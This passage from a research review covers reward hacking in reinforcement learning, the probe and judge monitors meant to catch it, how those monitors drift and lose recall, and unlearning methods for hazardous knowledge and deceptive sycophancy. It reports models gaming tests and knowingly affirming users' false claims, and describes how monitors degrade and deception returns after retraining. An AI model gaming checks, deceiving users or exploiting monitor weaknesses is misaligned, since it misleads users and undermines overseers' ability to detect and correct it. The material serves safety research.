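The researchers varied the signal by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold and the way they applied the monitor. Stronger signals went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) and more drift (−0.24, because drift is measured as a negative number). Based on the squared correlations, signal strength accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. A developer can therefore predict a stronger signal's effect on hacking better than its effect on the probe.

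The weakest penalties did nothing to prevent hacking. The strongest setting doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. In 40% of those runs, the model almost entirely stopped solving problems. The probe-monitored runs that collapsed this way had an average drift of −0.62, about twice the drift in ordinary runs.

One run shows why a developer should measure drift even when training seems to have gone well. It used the deception probe with the lower threshold, and the model never started hacking. At first, the probe flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the average drift was −0.2. The probe's recall on a saved collection of hacks fell from 89% before the run to 48% after it. A developer who looked only at the answers would have seen no hacks and almost no flags, and would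 have missed this decline.

Making the task easier reduces the need for a strong signal, because hacking then has less of an advantage. On easier programming problems, which the model initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all of them on the standard problems. By the earlier break-even calculation, a monitor with random errors would need to be about 76% accurate on the easier problems and 90% accurate on the standard ones.

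Wong and colleagues applied these lessons together in the other two environments. They used easier problems, lower thresholds and a more capable judge, and they used the probes for screening instead of penalties. For medical questions, the original probe penalty had not reduced hacking at all. The new probe setup reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the improved judge did about as well.

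The results were less even for biographies, where the improved judge eliminated hacking, a reduction of 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. Screening and easier problems slightly weakened the probe's effect. Screening can keep a probe from drifting, but it can't make up for a probe that misses most of the hacks.

### Why an earlier probe seemed to work

These failures seem to contradict the December 2025 study, *Steering RL Training*, in which a probe penalty reduced hacking to 0%, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. The two studies used quite different probes and numbers of runs:

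| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's training data | Hacks from the same kind of environment | Deception in other tasks |
| AUC on programming answers | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Number of runs | 3 | 10 |
| Steps per run | 200 | 400 |
| Runs that ended in hacking | None | Most |
| Representation drift | Not measured | −0.24 on average |

The 2025 probe was trained on answers from models that had already discovered the hack, including answers that used the exact loophole in the test. Its closest counterpart in the later study, the in-domain probe, also suppressed hacking well on new runs. The behavioural results are therefore mostly consistent. A probe can prevent a hack if it was trained on examples of that hack, but usually not if it was trained on deception in other settings.

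Three successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability. A method that fails 63% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time. One of the three runs that used the same probe for screening ended in hacking, and *Steering RL Training* warns that results varied considerably between runs.

The 2025 result doesn't show that the probe stayed accurate, either. Each penalty run produced at most three full hacks among about 51,000 answers, so almost all of the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms on honest answers. At 80% accuracy, it flagged about a fifth of the honest answers. In the later study, a penalty made up entirely of false alarms caused drift without any hacking. The same could have happened in 2025, and counting hacks would not have detected it.

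## Removing behaviour already learned: labelled and contrastive forget sets

A developer who discovers a problem in a finished model can no longer filter its training data or change its rewards. The usual option is unlearning, unless the developer trains a new model. The forget set, meaning the examples of what the model should unlearn, can consist of labelled documents or of contrasts between the model's own answers.

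### A labelled forget set

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) and 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. RMU is still a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it as the only comparison method for its larger models, and the paper's own method removes somewhat more than RMU.

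RMU's forget set contains papers and other documents on hazardous biology or hacking, and its retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. Training minimises

E_forget ‖h(x) − cu‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h(x) stands for the model's activations on document x at one chosen layer, and h₀(x) for the original model's activations on the same document. The vector u is a random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the activations on every forget document towards the same meaningless point. The second penalises any change on retain documents.

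Suppose a hazardous document has activations (3, 4), u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 10. The target is then (8, 6), so the first term starts at 5² + 2² = 29. For Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers set α to 1,200. At that weight, moving a retain document's activations by 0.1 adds 12 to the loss, so the weight updates have to affect hazardous text and almost nothing else.

The labels show which documents are hazardous but not where the model stores what it learned from them. The researchers chose the layer by trying several, and training changed parameters in only three layers.

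An earlier version of the method pushed the activations on the forget documents along a meaningful direction, computed by taking the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and subtracting those for the same sentence with "an expert". Further tests showed that a random direction worked equally well, because the method worked by making the activations on hazardous text abnormally large. The targeting therefore depended on the document labels and not on the contrast between the two sentences.

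RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But RMU also reduced accuracy on closely related subjects. In a 34-billion-parameter model, accuracy on college biology fell from 88.9% to 84.0%, and accuracy on virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%. The researchers had collected harmless biology texts that might have protected such subjects, but using them as the retain set taught the model some of what it was supposed to forget.

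### When the forget set is incomplete

Gaps within forget documents do little harm to unlearning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, 2025) hid random tokens in each forget document and then applied RMU to Zephyr-7B. The result hardly changed when they hid up to about 30% of the tokens, or when they had a language model rewrite the documents. The remaining words still conveyed the subject. These gaps are like random label errors, since every document and topic stayed in the forget set.

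Missing whole examples is more serious. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the problem of removing the effect of bad data when the developer has found only some of it. They added a small white patch to 500 of an image classifier's 50,000 training images and labelled all 500 as the same class. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch.

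Researchers normally judge unlearning by how closely it matches a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Here, even full retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found more than 80% of the altered images, because the remaining hundred or so were enough to teach the same association again. Any unlearning method that repairs the model by training on the rest of the data has the same problem.

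Goel and colleagues had more success with Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter far more to the forget set than to other data. It removed the effect of the patch even when they had identified only 10% of the altered images. In that experiment, it also lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points. It did nothing when they had swapped labels between cats and dogs, apparently because no small group of parameters caused the confusion.

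*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes such results to how regular the bad data are. If the errors are unrelated, such as random wrong labels, each undiscovered example mostly affects the model's answer to that example. If the bad examples share a pattern, a few of them can teach the model to apply it everywhere. Reward hacking is probably closer to the second case, since one trick can work on many problems.

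REM moves the idea of gradient routing to the period after training. It has four steps:

1. Add new units to the finished model.
2. Use only the known bad examples to remove their effect from the original parameters. This damages the model's general performance.
3. Repair the damage by training on all the data, including the undiscovered bad examples. The known bad examples all use the same subset of the new units, while every other example uses its own random subset.
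4. Delete the new units.

The shared subset comes to carry the bad behaviour. The hope is that undiscovered bad examples will also strengthen the new units instead of changing the original parameters back, much as absorption is supposed to work in gradient routing.

When half of the altered images were undiscovered, REM reduced the share on which the classifier gave the planted answer from 99% to about 10%, the chance rate for ten classes. Schoepf and colleagues also averaged results over three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. The classifier correctly labelled 81% of the corrupted images after REM, compared with 54% after retraining without the discovered ones. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% with both methods.

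These are good results, but they come from small image classifiers, and the undiscovered examples were of the same kind as the discovered ones. REM tolerates many missing labels, but these experiments don't show whether it can handle a coverage gap, where the forget set lacks a whole kind of example. For instance, if a forget set contained only overwritten tests, programs with hard-coded answers might not use the channel at all.

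A developer can also avoid marking bad examples. *SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) picks the 1,000 training images that the model predicts best, assumes their labels are right, and adjusts the parameters to favour the activation patterns those images produce. With random errors in 25% of the labels, this raised one classifier's accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. SCRUB, an unlearning method that received 200 known errors and 1,000 correct examples, reached 83.8%. The assumption that well-predicted examples are correct suits random errors, but a model that has thoroughly learned to cheat will also predict cheating examples well, so the method could treat them as correct.

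### Forgetting when to deceive

A forget set of documents suits knowledge that the model should never use. With deception, the developer wants to remove only the model's tendency to say something untrue under pressure, because the model still needs to know the truth to answer honestly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) therefore builds its forget set from pairs of contexts.

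A model answered each question twice. In one version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) made agreeing with the user the goal, and the user suggested a wrong answer. The other version was the question alone. A question was kept only if the model answered correctly in the neutral version and endorsed the user's false claim in the other. For example, QwQ-32B correctly answered in the neutral version that Concorde was assembled in Filton. When the user suggested a different place, the model repeated the correct answer in its written reasoning but then decided to confirm the user's wrong one.

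The researchers added a smaller number of cases in which the system prompt gave the model a persona with a reason to lie. Software did all the sorting, using benchmark answers and a language-model judge, so no person had to label anything. But the method collects deception only under the kinds of pressure they thought to apply.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), one of two standard methods tried on these pairs, makes the deceptive answer less likely without specifying a replacement. Suppose that, under pressure, a model endorses the false claim 60% of the time, responds with evasive flattery 30% of the time, and corrects the user 10% of the time. If training eliminates the first response and the others keep their proportions, the model will respond with evasive flattery 75% of the time and correct the user 25% of the time. Similarly, QwQ-32B mostly stopped making the false claims, but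 many of its answers still indicated how close the user's guess was to the truth.

The second approach trains the model to give its neutral answer under pressure. This removed nearly all the deception, but the model also learned to ignore the context, because the neutral answer and its reasoning never mention the pressure. It stopped following harmless instructions in the system prompt and revealed secrets it was supposed to keep, such as a surprise for a friend. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not have detected this damage.

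The proposed remedy, PACT, changes the second approach in two ways. It opens the model's neutral reasoning with a short added passage in which the model acknowledges the pressure and resolves to answer truthfully anyway. It also adds a retain set of harmless system-prompt tasks, including formatting rules, personas and secrets, and trains the model to imitate the original model's responses to them. Training alternates between the two kinds of data.

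The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, in that order. Both have 32 billion parameters, and each result comes from one training run. The deception rates are for 120 and 286 questions that the models had not trained on.

| Training | Deceptive answers under pressure | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4%, 66.6% | 28, 27 | 82.4%, 94.2% |
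| NPO | 25.0%, 2.5% | 25, 18 | 82.6%, 96.6% |
| Copying the neutral answer | 2.5%, 0.7% | 2, 2 | 54.8%, 74.8% |
| PACT | 2.5%, 1.0% | 25, 28 | 81.4%, 93.6% |

With PACT, the models were about as accurate under pressure as without it, so most of their remaining errors came from not knowing the answer. Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the retain set, the models kept only 6 and 9 of the 30 secrets. Without the passage acknowledging the pressure, they kept most of the secrets, but their reasoning usually didn't mention the user, which would matter to a developer who reads the reasoning to check for deception.

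Nearly all the questions in this test involved agreeing with a mistaken user. Tang and Khanna then tested how far the removal extends in the models that copied the neutral answer. It carried over well to reworded instructions and to users who repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, but it only halved the rate of lying on 300 new persona questions, from 44% to 21% in one model and from 35% to 18% in the other. Persona cases made up less than a fifth of the training examples, so a contrastive forget set also works best on the kind of deception it mostly contains.

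### How quickly removed behaviour returns

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can train it further, so researchers test unlearning by trying to reverse it. Shilov and colleagues did this with 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. Biology knowledge returned after 50 steps of further training in the model treated with RMU, 325 in the one trained with the biology-only filter, and 350 in those trained with the stricter filter or gradient masking.

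In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared RMU with three kinds of filtering in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, restoring medical knowledge after RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than after token removal, 3 times fewer than after loss masking, and 1.5 times fewer than after document filtering. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. Before retraining, however, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so a developer who tested the models only at that stage would have ranked RMU first.

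Deception returns even faster. Tang and Khanna trained for ten steps on deceptive answers to ten new questions. In the PACT version of QwQ-32B, the share of answers flagged as deceptive rose from 2.9% to 71.8%, about the same as before unlearning. In the other model, it rose from 6.8% to 77.7%, above its original rate. Ordinary further training did much less harm. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the rates in the models they tested were only 2.2% and 5.8%.

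Simulating the attack during unlearning could make the removal more durable. With this added to the method that copies the neutral answer, ten training steps on deceptive answers from the forget set raised the rate only to 4.0% in QwQ-32B and 10.7% in the other model. But training on 25 such examples overcame the protection in QwQ-32B, and the models ignored context even more than before.

### How much depends on the target, and how much on timing

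RMU differs from filtering in both target and timing, so these comparisons can't show which matters more. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving unlearning a perfect target. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the models' outputs were nearly identical.

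The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model when both were trained on it. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to reproduce the same predictions as the formerly bilingual one, was about as slow as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model and the third model had the same target, so the difference between them must come from what was already in the bilingual model's parameters. Unlearning had changed what the model did with Korean text without removing everything it had learned from that text.

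Tang and Khanna found signs of the same thing. After unlearning, their models still represented the pressure internally, and most of the change seemed to be a late-layer correction that a few training steps could cancel.

In the experiment on 1.8-billion-parameter models, the choice of target seems to matter more than the timing. Document filtering and token removal both act from the start of training, but token removal was almost nine times as resistant to retraining as document filtering. That difference comes from how finely the filter selects text and what it does with that text. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as resistant as RMU, which is applied after training.

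The Wikipedia results suggest the opposite. Recovery took 325 steps with the biology filter, 6.5 times as many as with RMU, and extending the filter to three related subjects added only 25 steps. Model size can't explain the disagreement, because Rathi and Radford found that RMU does worse relative to filtering as models grow. The subjects, labels and RMU settings all differed, and any of these could be responsible.

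Lee and colleagues also found a way to make unlearning last without better labels. They applied RMU and two other methods to the bilingual model, using labels for less than 0.01% of its training data. They then trained a new model from random parameters to imitate the unlearned one (distillation). The new model was much slower to relearn Korean, and in some cases nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A version that needs less compute starts from a partly scrambled copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, it resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute.

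The quality of the original unlearning still mattered. In a similar experiment on arithmetic, RMU removed less of the unwanted skill than one of the other methods and did more damage to the skills the researchers wanted to keep, so distillation helped it less. Developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, so adding an unlearning step first would take little extra work. But the new model learns by imitating the unlearned one, so distillation can pass on any misbehaviour that the forget set missed and the unlearned model still shows.
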